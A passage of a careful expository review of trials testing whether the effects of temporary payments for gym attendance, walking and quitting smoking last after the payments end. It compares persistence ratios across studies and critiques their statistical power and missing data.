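These trials are hard to compare because their gyms, payments and participants differ. Milkman, Gromet and colleagues dealt with that problem in *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (2021) by testing 54 programmes at once on 61,293 members of one American fitness chain, a design they call a megastudy. Each programme lasted four weeks and combined elements such as reminders, emails and very small rewards. According to American Spa's *Simple interventions increase gym visits study finds*, the basic version paid 22 cents a visit and raised attendance by 9%. Ventura Breeze, a local newspaper, reports that the researchers kept counting visits for ten weeks after the programmes ended.

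During the four weeks, 45% of the programmes significantly increased weekly gym visits, by 9% to 27%. The most successful one gave people a small bonus for coming back after a missed workout. After the four weeks, only 8% of the programmes, or about four of the 54, had a significant effect. Even if none had a lasting effect, we would expect one or two to pass the usual significance test by chance.

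A count of significant results exaggerates how much of the effect was lost. An even split would put about 1,100 members in each programme. If a programme raises attendance by 15% and a third of that survives, the remaining rise is 5%, which is difficult to detect even with 1,100 people. When Milkman and colleagues looked only at the programmes that had worked during the four weeks, the effect carried over in about the same proportion as in earlier research. So the megastudy gives no reason to think that the effects of these cheap programmes fade unusually fast. It does suggest that the remaining effects are small in absolute terms, because the initial effects were small.

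The megastudy also does not isolate the effect of withdrawing money. When a programme ended, the reminders and emails stopped along with the rewards, so the effect on attendance may have faded partly because people no longer received a text message on the day they had planned to go.

### What the pooled trials add

Reviews that combine many trials can detect smaller effects, though most of the recent trials paid people to walk. *Financial incentives for physical activity in adults* (Salmani, Prapavessis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 29 trials published since June 2018, with 9,604 participants and a median reward of $1.19 a day. The payments raised daily steps by 0.52 standard deviations while they lasted and by 0.20 after they ended. (The standard deviation measures how much people differ, and dividing by it puts different trials on a common scale.) The 95% interval for the second figure,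 0.01 to 0.40, barely excludes zero. Only eight of the 29 trials followed people after the payments ended, for 7.3 weeks on average, and three of the eight reported a benefit.

The 0.52 is an average over 15 trials and the 0.20 is an average over five, so the two cover different groups of people, and dividing one by the other doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much of the effect persists. The division gives 38%, but the true share would be 67% if the payments in those five trials had raised steps by 0.30 standard deviations, and 25% if they had raised them by 0.80.

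The ratio also depends on the scale. The same review reports 1,128 extra steps a day during payment and 573 afterwards, which would make the ratio 0.51. The five trials measured the lasting effect at 1, 3, 4, 12 and 26 weeks after the payments ended, so their average doesn't describe how much of the effect is left at any particular time. The most encouraging result comes from the longest follow-up, in a trial by Fanaroff and colleagues that enrolled 1,068 people, paid for activity for a year and still found a benefit six months later.

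*Financial incentives for physical activity in adults* (Mitchell, Orstad and colleagues, 2020), a review of 23 trials, found 607 extra steps a day during payment and 514 after it ended. The results of *The Impact of Financial Incentives on Physical Activity*, a 2021 meta-analysis of 51 trials, were much less encouraging. It found a larger drop and reported attendance at gyms and classes separately.

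| Review | Measure | During payment | After payment | After ÷ during |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues | Steps a day | 607 | 514 | 0.85 |
| Salmani and colleagues | Steps a day | 1,128 | 573 | 0.51 |
| Salmani and colleagues | Steps, standardised | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| *The Impact of Financial Incentives on Physical Activity* | Steps, standardised | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| *The Impact of Financial Incentives on Physical Activity* | Gym or class attendance, standardised | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

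None of the figures in the last column is a true persistence ratio. The one from Mitchell and colleagues comes closest, because all nine trials with follow-up data were among the 12 that supplied the figure for the incentive period, but the other three could have raised or lowered the incentive-period average.

Mitchell and colleagues also found that only four of 18 trials reported a benefit after the payments ended, which they acknowledge doesn't fit their pooled result. The pooled average includes only nine of those trials, and the other nine may have had worse results. Another likely reason for the mismatch is that small trials often miss real effects. The pooled average is better evidence than the count that some extra walking outlasts the payments, at least for a few weeks, but it doesn't show whether most of the effect survives or less than half.

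Follow-up is also harder for walking than for gym attendance. Researchers can count someone's steps only while she carries a phone or wears a tracker, and people who have stopped walking may well stop wearing the tracker too. A gym records every member's visits, even if she has lost interest in the study. Yet none of the 29 trials that Salmani and colleagues reviewed, which do not include the megastudy, measured gym attendance after the payments ended. The best pooled estimate for gym attendance is still the one from 2021, in which the effect drops from 0.46 standard deviations to 0.10.

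## Whether the length and form of payment change what remains

After the payments stopped, 43% of the increase in gym visits remained in Chicago and 13% in Berkeley. The two schemes had different rules as well as different participants, so a better-designed payment might make more of the increase last. Testing this requires randomly assigning different designs to similar people, which several teams have done in workplace and university gyms.

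### Paying for a fixed routine

If a habit is a response to a cue, payments should work better when they reward exercise at the same time each day. *Creating Exercise Habits Using Incentives* (Beshears, Lee and colleagues, 2020) tested this on 2,508 Google employees who wanted to exercise more. Every participant chose a two-hour window for weekday workouts and received a reminder 15 minutes before it opened. For four weeks, the "flexible" groups earned $3 or $7 for each weekday they exercised at the company gym for at least half an hour. The "routine" groups earned the same amounts, but only if they started inside their window. A control group of 132 participants earned nothing.

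The table shows how many more visits per week each group made than the control group, which averaged 1.11 visits a week during the paid month and 0.76 in the month after.

| Group | Paid month | Following four weeks | Persistence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible, $3 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Flexible, $7 | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Routine, $3 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Routine, $7 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

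Flexible payment produced more exercise in both periods. With the two payment levels combined, the flexible groups made 0.19 more visits a week than the routine groups during the paid month and 0.10 more afterwards. The later difference could be due to chance (p < 0.10), but the evidence is stronger that the flexible groups were more likely, by 6 percentage points, to visit at least once in a given week.

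The routine groups may have kept less of their increase in exercise because they had practised less. To account for this, Beshears and colleagues compared the $7 routine group with the $3 flexible group, which had exercised about equally often during the paid month. The routine group had concentrated its visits inside the time window, so under the simplest cue-based theory its attendance should have held up better. Instead, its attendance fell by 0.14 more visits a week than the flexible group's (p < 0.05).

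That result doesn't establish that routines weaken habits. Most of the 0.14 arises because the routine group attended slightly more while the payments lasted, by 0.11 visits a week, a difference that could be due to chance. After the payments ended, the flexible group attended only 0.04 more visits a week, with a 95% interval from about 0.10 in favour of routine to 0.18 in favour of flexibility. The comparison does count against the idea that a month of regular timing makes a habit much stronger.

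Most of the regularity also disappeared after the payments stopped. During the paid month, 78% of the routine groups' workout days included a visit inside the chosen window, compared with 51% in the flexible groups. Afterwards, the figures were 55% for the routine groups, 47% for the flexible groups and 51% for the control group.

Beshears and colleagues explain their results with a model in which each kind of visit, inside or outside the chosen window, makes only the same kind easier next time. Paying for visits inside the window adds some new ones, but it also moves visits that people would have made at other times, so they get less practice at going when the window doesn't suit them. In this model, routine payments work better only if the window is by far the best time to go. At Google it often wasn't, since 64% of participants with no financial reason to stick to their window could have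 chosen another one that captured more of their actual visits. The researchers suggest that routine payments would suit flossing, which many people find easiest just before bed.

A stricter version of the cue theory could still be true despite this experiment. A two-hour window is a less specific cue than the end of a particular lecture, and the flexible groups received the same daily reminder as the routine groups.

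In the same experiment, raising the payment from $3 to $7 added 0.30 visits a week while the payments continued but only 0.06 afterwards, which is indistinguishable from zero. Even if the larger payment builds a stronger habit, the gain is small for the extra money spent.

### A commitment once the payments end

A payment can get a present-biased person through the first weeks, but afterwards she may still be tempted to stay at home each day. Royer, Stehr and Sydnor (2012), in *Incentives, Commitments and Habit Formation in Exercise*, therefore tried following the payment with a commitment device. They recruited 1,000 employees at the Midwestern headquarters of a Fortune 500 company. The paid workers earned $10 per visit to the company gym, for up to three visits a week over four weeks. They also received free membership for the month, and new members got $20 for joining.

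When the month ended, the researchers offered about half of the paid workers a contract. A worker who signed put up as much of her own money as she liked and promised that, for the next eight weeks, she would not go more than 14 days without visiting the gym. If she broke the promise, the money went to charity. The other paid workers received an email encouraging them to set the same goal with no money at stake, so the comparison isolates the effect of offering a financial commitment.

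In the control group, about 20% of workers visited the gym in a typical week. The payments raised that by 18 percentage points in the group that was not later offered a contract and by 20 points in the group that was. In weeks 5 to 13, the increases were 3 points without the offer and 9 points with it, or 17% and 45% of the original effects. The contracts were in force for nearly all of those weeks, so the 45% does not show what people do without an incentive.

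The better test is weeks 14 to 52, when neither group had any money at stake. Attendance in the group without the offer was no longer distinguishable from the control group's. In the group with the offer, it was still 25% (roughly 5 percentage points) higher. *Incentives, Commitments, and Habit Formation in Exercise* (Royer, Stehr and Sydnor, 2015), the published version of the study, reports effects still detectable several years after the payments.

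These figures cover everyone who received the offer, so the lasting effect can't be explained by signers being keener than other people. The effect is surprisingly large, though, given that only 12% signed. A gap of 6 percentage points across the whole group in weeks 5 to 13 implies that the contract raised weekly attendance among signers by about 50 points. The contract required one visit a fortnight, so it would raise attendance that much for someone who would otherwise never have gone and who made exactly the required visits. But only 63% of signers kept the contract, and many were already going regularly. Some may have gone well beyond the minimum, as Royer and colleagues suggest, and chance may also have exaggerated the effect.

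Much of the lasting gain came from workers who were not gym members beforehand. Among them, the payment alone left attendance 3 to 4 points above the control group for the rest of the year, about a quarter of its original effect. With the contract offer, the gain was 9 points at first and 6 points over the longer run, although by then the difference between the two paid groups of non-members was no longer statistically significant. Among existing members, the payment alone had no long-run effect.

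Royer and colleagues found no sign that the contract appealed mainly to workers who recognised their self-control problems, although standard theory predicts that it would. Among people who exercised less than they wanted to, those who were overoptimistic about their future exercise were, if anything, more likely to sign. Workers who already exercised regularly signed at least as often as the others. These comparisons are not experimental and the samples are small, but they suggest that an employer needn't wait for workers to recognise their self-control problems before offering a contract.

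There are two plausible reasons why the effect outlasted the contracts. Signers practised for three months instead of one, which may have been long enough to form a habit. Alternatively, the offer may have taught people to make their own commitments later. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Paying more at the start, or on and off

With a fixed budget, a payer can spread the money evenly or concentrate it at the start. Suppose that joining the gym takes the student in the earlier example 4 units of effort. She gives tomorrow's effort half the weight of today's, so putting off joining until tomorrow seems to save her 2 units. The visit also feels 1 unit worse than staying at home, so she will join only on a day when the payment exceeds 3 units. If she is naive, she will otherwise keep planning to join tomorrow. Once she has joined, she will go for any payment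 over 1 unit. An even payment of 2 units a visit would never get her to join. A payment of 5 units at first and half a unit later would, but she would stop going when the payment dropped.

In *The Structure of Health Incentives*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues tested this trade-off on 980 employees of a Fortune 500 company. Over eight weeks, each person in the two main paid groups could earn up to $160 for going to the company gym twice a week. The constant scheme paid $10 a visit throughout, while the front-loaded scheme paid $25 a visit for the first two weeks and $5 after that.

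Front-loading had no advantage. The two schemes raised the share of non-members who joined by the same 10 percentage points, perhaps because $10 was already enough to stop people putting off joining. Existing members came only slightly more often for $25 than for $10, and then came significantly less often for $5. In the eight weeks after the payments, the constant group kept about half of its increase, and the front-loaded group kept none. This would happen if the habit stock decayed quickly, because the visits the $25 payments bought were already six weeks old when the scheme ended. Even the constant group's gain disappeared within a few months.

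The researchers also paid existing members $10 a visit in eight randomly chosen weeks out of sixteen, on the theory that habit would keep them coming in the unpaid weeks. If habit played no part, the average effect over the sixteen weeks would be half the constant scheme's effect during its eight paid weeks. It was actually between 60% and 100% of the constant scheme's effect, depending on how they measured it.

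This is good evidence of a short-lived habit, but not evidence that the on-and-off scheme is better. The constant group also kept about half of its gain for eight weeks after payments ended, so its average effect over the sixteen weeks was about 75% of its effect while paid, in the middle of the range for the on-and-off scheme. Carrera and colleagues compared the two schemes over 24 weeks and found a slight advantage for on-and-off payment that could easily be chance.

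### Unpredictable rewards

Employees in the on-and-off scheme knew in advance which weeks were paid, but research on animals suggests that unpredictable rewards might work better. Psychologists use the term extinction for the decline of a behaviour when learning continues but the reward has stopped. In many laboratory experiments, extinction is slower if the behaviour was rewarded only some of the time. Someone paid for every visit notices at once when the money stops, whereas someone who has often gone unpaid is used to carrying on without it.

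Arad, Gneezy and Mograbi (2022), in *Intermittent Incentives to Encourage Exercising in the Long Run*, tested intermittent rewards on 213 students at Tel Aviv University who rarely or never exercised. All received free gym membership for six months, and three of the four groups also earned money during the first two months. One group received 20 shekels (about $5.50) for every visit. A second received 20 shekels after the first visit, 40 after two more, 60 after another three, and so on, so the rewards became larger but less frequent. A third received 50 shekels after a random number of visits, which the students knew would be between one and four.

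| Average visits per student | Months 1–2 (paid) | Months 3–6 (unpaid) | Persistence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3.12 | 3.47 | |
| Payment for every visit | 8.85 | 5.30 | 0.16 |
| Larger, less frequent rewards | 11.07 | 6.53 | 0.19 |
| Unpredictable rewards | 7.17 | 6.04 | 0.32 |

The ratios compare visits per month because the unpaid period was twice as long as the paid one. The unpredictable scheme has the highest ratio partly because it increased attendance least while it lasted. The less frequent rewards led to the most extra visits after payments stopped, about three per student over four months, compared with two and a half for unpredictable rewards and just under two for payment at every visit.

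Arad and colleagues found no evidence that the three payment schemes differed in their lasting effect (p between 0.70 and 0.88). They stress that the two intermittent schemes beat the control group after the payments ended, while payment at every visit did not, but this doesn't show that intermittent payment beat payment at every visit. The trial could reliably detect only differences of about four visits or more, and the paid groups differed by little more than one.

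Twelve and eighteen months after the start, students who had earned unpredictable rewards reported more exercise than the controls. Both differences are only marginally significant (p < 0.10), and the three paid groups again did not differ significantly from one another. A programming error made the unpredictable scheme more generous than Arad and colleagues intended. It drew numbers from one to three instead of one to four, which raised the average reward from 20 shekels a visit to 25.

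Lipman and colleagues write that intermittent rewards have proved better than fixed payments at sustaining gym attendance. The Tel Aviv results fit that idea, but the trial is much too small to establish it.

### Paying for longer

In the habit-stock model, a few extra weeks of payment make a permanent difference only if there is a threshold to cross. Carrera and colleagues tested the length of payment on people who had not been gym members. They offered one group $10 a visit for eight weeks and another group the same rate for four. The shorter offer persuaded less than half as many people to join, but after the payments ended, the share still exercising was only slightly smaller in the four-week group. The longer offer seems mainly to have attracted people who had little interest in the gym and stopped going once they were no longer paid.

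The shorter scheme probably has the better persistence ratio, because it produced nearly as many lasting exercisers from a smaller initial response. An employer who cares about how many people are still exercising would get similar results from either scheme, but the longer one would cost much more. Doubling the length also doubled what people could earn, so the extra joiners may have come for the larger total. The test provides little evidence about payments lasting six months or a year.

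### The case for permanent support

None of these designs reliably preserved most of a payment's effect. Lipman and colleagues conclude from the wider literature on health incentives that "long-term behaviour change requires long term behavioural support". They report that the effects of incentives typically decline within three months after the incentives are removed, and they want payers who need a sustained change to develop schemes that can run long term.

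They concede that some behaviours need to change only briefly. A payment for a vaccination needs to work only once, and a woman who stops smoking during pregnancy benefits her baby even if she later relapses. They also concede that many payers can't afford permanent schemes, and suggest that intermittent payments, or payments that fade out as a habit develops, might be a substitute.

The gym experiments mostly support pessimism about temporary payments. At the Fortune 500 companies, the effect of a simple payment largely disappeared within a few months, except among some people who were new to the gym. At Google, daily email reminders continued for ten months after the payments ended, but the paid groups' advantage shrank. In weeks 11 to 40, the paid groups were 5 percentage points more likely than the controls to visit in a given week, a difference that chance could explain. If long-term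 support is necessary, daily emails don't seem to be enough.

The commitment experiment is the strongest evidence against the idea that payment must be permanent. Its contracts lasted eight weeks and the money at stake was the workers' own, but the gain lasted at least a year. Few people signed, so the experiment needs repeating. Some effects also last outside the gym. Carrera and colleagues list four studies in which behaviour outlasted the incentive, including the West Bengal handwashing experiment and one by Loewenstein, Price and Volpp (2016), who paid schoolchildren to eat fruit and vegetables. Washing one's hands or eating an apple takes far less time and effort than a trip to the gym, so temporary payments may be enough for behaviours that are easy to repeat.

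Permanent payment also keeps rewarding people who would now carry on without it, an expense that temporary payment largely avoids. Lipman and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem at a Dutch insurer, which overhauled its exercise rewards partly because so many recipients were already active. Evidence that the effects of temporary payments fade is therefore not enough to justify permanent ones. A payer would also need to know how much extra exercise each further month of payment produces. To measure that, researchers would have to keep paying a random half of the participants for years after stopping the other half's payments, and none of these gym experiments did so.

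## Smoking cessation: staying stopped after the rewards end

A temporary payment may work better for quitting smoking than for taking up exercise. A smoker who stops goes through nicotine withdrawal, which is worst in the first days and weeks, and abstaining usually gets easier after that. A student who joins a gym gets fitter, but every visit still takes time and effort. If a smoker needs a reward only to get through withdrawal, the payer can end the payments once her symptoms have passed.

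Suppose, using invented numbers, that a smoker values a day without cigarettes at 4 units. In the first weeks, such a day causes her 8 units of discomfort, but after two months it causes only 2. A payment worth 5 units a day raises the benefit to 9, so she gets through the first weeks. When the payment stops, the benefit of 4 still exceeds the discomfort of 2, so she keeps abstaining. In the habit-stock model, her smoking habit also weakens while she abstains, just as a gym habit weakens when someone stops going.

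This is only a hypothesis. One reason to doubt it is that cues such as a morning coffee or a partner who smokes may still trigger cravings long after withdrawal ends.

It would count against the hypothesis if many paid quitters relapsed just after their last payment, with no similar burst among unpaid quitters who had abstained for as long. A slightly higher relapse rate among paid quitters would not be enough, because payment probably attracts some people who are less determined to quit. It would also count against the hypothesis if people well past withdrawal often relapsed, or if paying for a year produced many more lasting quitters than paying for three months.

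### The Cochrane review

*Incentives for smoking cessation* (Notley, Gentry and colleagues, 2025) reviews the largest body of evidence, with 48 trials in workplaces, clinics and communities and 14 more in pregnancy. It was published by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. At the last follow-up, 6 to 24 months after the start, people offered incentives were 1.52 times as likely to be abstinent as the controls. This risk ratio comes from 39 trials with 18,303 participants and has a 95% interval of 1.33 to 1.74. It corresponds to about 108 quitters per 1,000 people with incentives and 71 without.

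Seven of the 39 trials were still paying participants at the last follow-up. The ratio is 1.63 in those seven and 1.46 in the rest, with an interval of 1.23 to 1.73 for the latter. The difference could easily be chance (P = 0.36). But the published intervals are also consistent with a ratio about 40% higher in the trials that were still paying, so the comparison doesn't rule out that the effect fades substantially after payments stop. It also compares different trials, so it can't show what happened to the same people when their payments stopped.

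Notley and colleagues say the effect lasts at least six months after the incentives end. This goes beyond their data, because they required each trial to follow people for six months from the start of the programme, and half of the 48 trials followed them no longer than that. If a trial pays people for three months and measures abstinence at six, it covers only three months without payment.

Some trials did follow participants for longer after the rewards ended. The largest, with 4,190 employees at 101 worksites around Bangkok, offered bonuses worth $20 to $40, deposits of the workers' own money, or both. The incentives ended after three months. Nine months later, every incentive group still had significantly more validated abstainers than the control group.

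### How a stable ratio can hide relapses

A risk ratio that stays at about 1.5 means that similar fractions of both groups' quitters relapse. Those fractions can be large. Here is an invented trial with 1,000 smokers in each group.

| Abstainers | Paid group | Control group | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the last payment | 300 | 200 | 1.5 | 100 |
| Six months later | 150 | 100 | 1.5 | 50 |
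| Two years later | 60 | 40 | 1.5 | 20 |

By the end, four-fifths of the quitters in each group have relapsed, so the ratio of the groups' quit rates hasn't changed. The persistence ratio, which compares the differences between the groups, falls to 0.5 and then to 0.2. A payer who wants to know how many extra non-smokers the payments produced needs the last column.

The Cochrane review lacks data on relapse after the incentives end for most trials. Notley and colleagues note that researchers don't routinely report relapse, and they ask researchers to track what happens to each person after the incentives end in future trials.

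The risk ratio falls over time in other pooled results. *The Effectiveness of Financial Incentives for Health Behaviour Change*, a 2014 meta-analysis, reports a risk ratio of 2.48 for smoking outcomes measured within six months and 1.50 for later ones. In the Cochrane review's pregnancy trials, it is 2.78 at the end of pregnancy and 2.13 at the longest follow-up, up to 48 weeks after the birth. The earlier and later figures come from partly different sets of trials, but they suggest that the relative effect shrinks as well as the absolute one.

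### American employees

Volpp and colleagues (2009), in *A randomized, controlled trial of financial incentives for smoking cessation*, measured abstinence during and after payment. They offered employees of a large American company up to $750. Part of the money was for completing a cessation programme. The rest was $250 for passing a test at six months and $400 for passing one at twelve, according to Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*. The control group received information about cessation programmes but no money for quitting.

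About a year after joining, 14.7% of the paid group and 5.0% of the controls were abstinent. Six months after the last payment, the figures were 9.4% and 3.6%. The difference between the groups fell from 9.7 percentage points to 5.8, giving a persistence ratio of 0.60, while the risk ratio fell only slightly, from 2.9 to 2.6. As in the invented trial, many people in both groups had relapsed.

If everyone who was abstinent at the later test had also been abstinent at the earlier one, 36% of the paid quitters and 28% of the unpaid quitters relapsed in those six months. The control group had only about 22 quitters, so the difference could be due to chance. There is no sign of the large burst of relapses that would count against the withdrawal hypothesis. The persistence ratio is also higher than in the Chicago and Berkeley gym studies, but the smokers' payments were larger and lasted much longer,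 so the higher ratio may not be due to the difference between quitting smoking and going to the gym.

Halpern and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation*, enrolled employees of the pharmacy chain CVS and their relatives and friends. Some could earn about $800 for abstaining. Others had to deposit their own money, which they would lose if they smoked. Through six months, when the last payment was due, 15.7% of people in the reward groups stayed abstinent, compared with 6.0% of those with usual care. The reward groups still had a higher abstinence rate at 12 months.

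The trial's results also depended on who agreed to take part. According to Notley and colleagues, most people accepted the rewards but only about one in ten accepted the deposit, so the rewards produced more quitters overall at every follow-up. Among people who would have accepted either scheme, however, the deposits worked better. The incentives cost between $800 and $890 for each person who was abstinent at six months, and every later relapse raises the cost per lasting quitter.

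### A deposit contract in the Philippines

Giné and colleagues tested a contract in which smokers risked only their own money. Representatives of a bank on the island of Mindanao approached people they saw smoking in the street and offered a randomly chosen group of them a savings account. A smoker opened it with at least 50 pesos, about $1, and could add to it for six months but not withdraw. At the end she took a urine test for nicotine and its by-products. If she passed, the bank returned her money without interest. Otherwise, it gave the money to charity.

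Only 11% of those offered the account signed up. They deposited 550 pesos on average, about a fifth of a month's income and roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes over the six months. Two-thirds of them failed to quit.

Even so, people offered the contract were about 3 percentage points more likely than the controls to pass the test at six months. At 12 months, half a year after anyone last had money at stake, they were 3.4 to 5.7 points more likely to pass. In the control group, 8.9% to 14.7% passed, depending on how the researchers counted people they couldn't test. The persistence ratio is therefore at least 1, which is very unusual.

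The 12-month result is also more trustworthy than the six-month one. The bank arranged the six-month test up to four weeks in advance, so a smoker could pass by abstaining for a few days. Smokers got a day or two's notice of the 12-month test and earned nothing for passing it.

The size of the effect is harder to believe. If 11% of people signed the contract and a third of them quit, the signers who quit were about 3.7% of everyone offered it, and some of them would have quit anyway. These six-month successes therefore can't explain a 12-month effect of 5.7 points, or even comfortably explain one of 3.4. Some signers who failed the first test may have quit later, since a failed attempt can lead to a successful one. Chance may also have exaggerated the effect, as it may have in the workplace gym experiment that had a similar sign-up rate. Giné and colleagues disclose that Karlan was president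 of a company that offers commitment contracts online, which is another reason to want a replication.

A bank employee also visited most clients weekly to collect deposits. J-PAL's *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines* notes that nobody knows how much of the effect came from the money and how much from this regular contact.

The surprise test avoids a problem that affects most comparisons of abstinence during and after payment. Smokers who are paid for passing a test have a reason to cheat or to stop briefly, and that reason disappears when the payments end. Some people who appear to relapse may therefore never have really quit. Researchers in a British pregnancy trial checked for this with blood samples left over from routine care. Notley and colleagues report that the samples confirmed 14 of 18 apparent quitters in the paid group and 4 of 5 in the control group.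 The rates are similar, but the numbers are too small to rule out extra cheating among the paid smokers.

### An effect that disappeared between weeks 12 and 26

In *Financial Incentives for Smoking Cessation Among Socioeconomically Disadvantaged Adults*, Kendzor, Businelle and colleagues (2024) studied 320 people in Oklahoma City who had no health insurance or were on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Everyone could get counselling and free medication, usually nicotine patches with gum or lozenges. Half could also earn up to $250 in gift cards for not smoking, with the last $50 available 12 weeks after the quit day.

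According to HealthDay (2024), the odds of abstinence were about three times as high in the paid group at weeks 4, 8 and 12. At week 26 the difference was no longer statistically significant. The trial was still paying people at week 12, so only the week 26 measurement was taken after payments ended.

The trial was too small to establish that the effect vanished once the money stopped. Kendzor and colleagues chose its size to detect a rise in abstinence from 10% to 22%. The average effect in the Cochrane review is a rise from 7.1% to 10.8%. A trial needs about 930 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and this one had about 160. The free nicotine replacement also ended at week 12, so people in both groups lost another source of help at the same time.

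The week-26 result also depends on what the researchers assume about people they couldn't reach. They had smoking data for only 65% of participants at that point, partly because of the pandemic, and the main analysis counts everyone else as smoking. Kendzor and colleagues also analyzed the data using multiple imputation, which fills in each missing answer several times with plausible values based on what is known about the person. In that analysis, the odds of abstinence were 2.29 times as high in the paid group, a significant difference.

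Neither method is clearly right. The imputation used people's earlier smoking status, so someone who was abstinent at week 12 and then stopped attending had a good chance of being counted as abstinent at week 26. The paid group had more such people, so if quitters who relapse tend to avoid the clinic, the imputation overstates the effect of the payments. Counting all the missing people as smokers probably understates it, because some people miss appointments for reasons unrelated to smoking.

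### New mothers, three to four years later

*Financial incentives for maintaining postpartum smoking abstinence* (Ussher, Best and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up. The trial enrolled 462 women in England who had stopped smoking during pregnancy with the help of financial incentives. One group received usual care. The second could earn up to £60 in vouchers for staying abstinent over the first three months after the birth, and a partner, friend or relative who supported them could earn another £60. The third was offered the same, plus a further £180 over the following nine months.

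| | Usual care | 3 months of vouchers | 12 months of vouchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of women | 149 | 154 | 159 |
| Validated abstinence at 1 year | 28.2% | 21.4% | 39.6% |
| Validated abstinence at 3–4 years | 7.4% | 12.3% | 16.4% |
| No smoking data at 3–4 years | 45.6% | 35.7% | 31.4% |

The women in the usual-care group had earned vouchers for abstaining while pregnant, so their results are also evidence about what happens after payments end. When they joined the trial, the average participant had not smoked for 23 weeks, so withdrawal was long over. Yet a year after the birth, the researchers could confirm abstinence in only 28% of the usual-care group. The true share may be higher, because the trial counted a single lapse as relapse and missing women as smokers. Even allowing for that, most of these women smoked again despite having gotten through withdrawal. The birth had removed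 one of their main reasons for abstaining, and about a third of the participants lived with a smoker.

The effect of the year of vouchers lasted much better when measured against usual care than against three months of vouchers. Women in the year-long group were 11.4 percentage points ahead of usual care at one year, when the payments were ending, and 9.0 points ahead at three to four years, a persistence ratio of 0.79. They were 18.2 points ahead of the three-month group at one year but only 4.0 points ahead later, a ratio of 0.22. The ratios differ so much because the three-month group was behind usual care at one year and ahead of it at three to four years. Paying for three months is unlikely to hinder quitting at one year and then help it later, so chance or missing data probably explains at least part of the reversal.

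Missing data is a serious problem in this study. The researchers didn't contact women who had reported smoking at one year, since they had already relapsed. They also left out 29 women who couldn't be reached at one year and had declined further research. They tried to reach the remaining 267, and succeeded with 58% of those from the 12-month group, 48% from the three-month group and 31% from usual care. The rule that missing people count as smokers therefore applied to many more of the usual-care women than of the women in the other two groups.

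Among the women the researchers reached, the groups hardly differed. Validated abstinence was 46% in the 12-month group, 48% in the three-month group and 42% in usual care. If the researchers had reached as many women in usual care as in the 12-month group, and had still found 42% abstinent, the usual-care figure in the table would be about 14% instead of 7.4%. The 12-month group's lead would shrink from 9 points to about 2.5.

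That calculation is probably too pessimistic. Ussher and colleagues point out that women who have relapsed typically avoid follow-up, while those who have succeeded are keen to take part. If so, the response in the usual-care group was low partly because more of those women were smoking. But women who had received vouchers for a year may also have been more willing to talk to the service that provided them. The true effect probably lies between 2.5 and 9 points.

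Statistical significance matters less here than it seems to, because the estimated effect was nearly the same whether or not the result was significant. The trial compared three pairs of groups, so the researchers lowered the usual threshold of 0.05 to 0.017 to limit the risk of a false positive. When they adjusted only for where the women joined the trial, the odds of abstinence were 2.51 times as high with 12 months of vouchers as with usual care, and the P value was 0.016, just below the threshold. They then also adjusted for education, age, depression and smoking before pregnancy, which they had chosen in advance as likely predictors of abstinence. The odds ratio fell only slightly, to 2.44, but the P value rose to 0.027, so the result was no longer significant.

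Nothing important changed between those two analyses. How the researchers handled women with missing data matters more. The odds ratio fell to 2.02 when they left these women out and to 1.93 when they imputed their answers. In both cases the P value was about 0.075, which misses even the ordinary threshold. The trial is suggestive evidence that a year of vouchers can have an effect lasting years, but it can't show whether a year is better than three months.

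### Why two reviews disagree

*Personal financial incentives for changing habitual health-related behaviors*, a 2015 review by Mantzari and colleagues, reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion than the Cochrane review. In its pooled trials of payments for changing smoking and other health behaviours, the odds of meeting the target were still 2.11 times as high in the paid groups two to three months after the incentives ended. Later effects were not significant, and Mantzari and colleagues conclude that the changes ultimately disappear and that people do not seem to form new habits.

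The Cochrane review measures follow-up from the start of the programme, whereas Mantzari and colleagues measure it from the last payment. If a trial pays people for three months and tests them at six, its result counts as "long-term" in the Cochrane review but as a result three months after payment ends in Mantzari and colleagues' review. Many of the Cochrane trials roughly fit this pattern, so the two reviews partly cover the same period, and their findings for it agree.

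The Mantzari and Cochrane reviews disagree mainly about what happens later, where Mantzari and colleagues had little data. They had nine smoking studies covering three to six months after the payments stopped, and two of these found a significant benefit. The 34 trials in their analysis had an average of about 310 participants, but detecting the average effect in the Cochrane review takes about 1,860. Most trials of that size would therefore find nothing significant even if the effect had survived in full. Mantzari and colleagues acknowledge that their later results may reflect a lack of statistical power, but they state their conclusion more firmly than that caveat allows.

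Volpp's and Giné's studies were the two that found a benefit. Mantzari and colleagues suggest that both succeeded because they combined large samples with large rewards. The large samples are a good explanation, but the large rewards are a weaker one. In Giné's study, in the Philippines, the reward was the return of the smoker's own money, and the Bangkok trial later found lasting effects with bonuses of $20 to $40. Notley and colleagues compared 16 newer trials and found no relationship between the total reward and the effect, though they call the comparison crude because the same sum is worth more in some countries than in others.

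The Cochrane review also had more recent evidence, because its searches ran to November 2023 and those of Mantzari and colleagues stopped in July 2012. It is therefore the better guide to whether any effect on smoking outlasts the payments, and it shows that some effect very probably does. But neither review shows how much of the original effect is left after a year or more without payment.

The evidence also doesn't establish that quitting lasts better than other behaviour changes people are paid to make. In the review by Mantzari and colleagues, smoking was the only behaviour with a significant effect after the incentives ended, but five of the seven smoking comparisons at two to three months were in pregnant women. In a direct comparison more than six months after the last payment, the effect on smoking was about the same as the effect on the other outcomes, all of which were measures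 of weight. That comparison used seven results for smoking and six for weight, and its 95% interval is wide enough that the effect on smoking could have been considerably larger or smaller than the effect on weight.

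## Study effort and what students keep after the rewards end

A student who stops studying still knows some of what she learned while she was being paid. This makes rewards for study harder to evaluate than rewards for exercise, because most education experiments measure test scores, which can stay higher after the extra effort stops.

### Effort and knowledge

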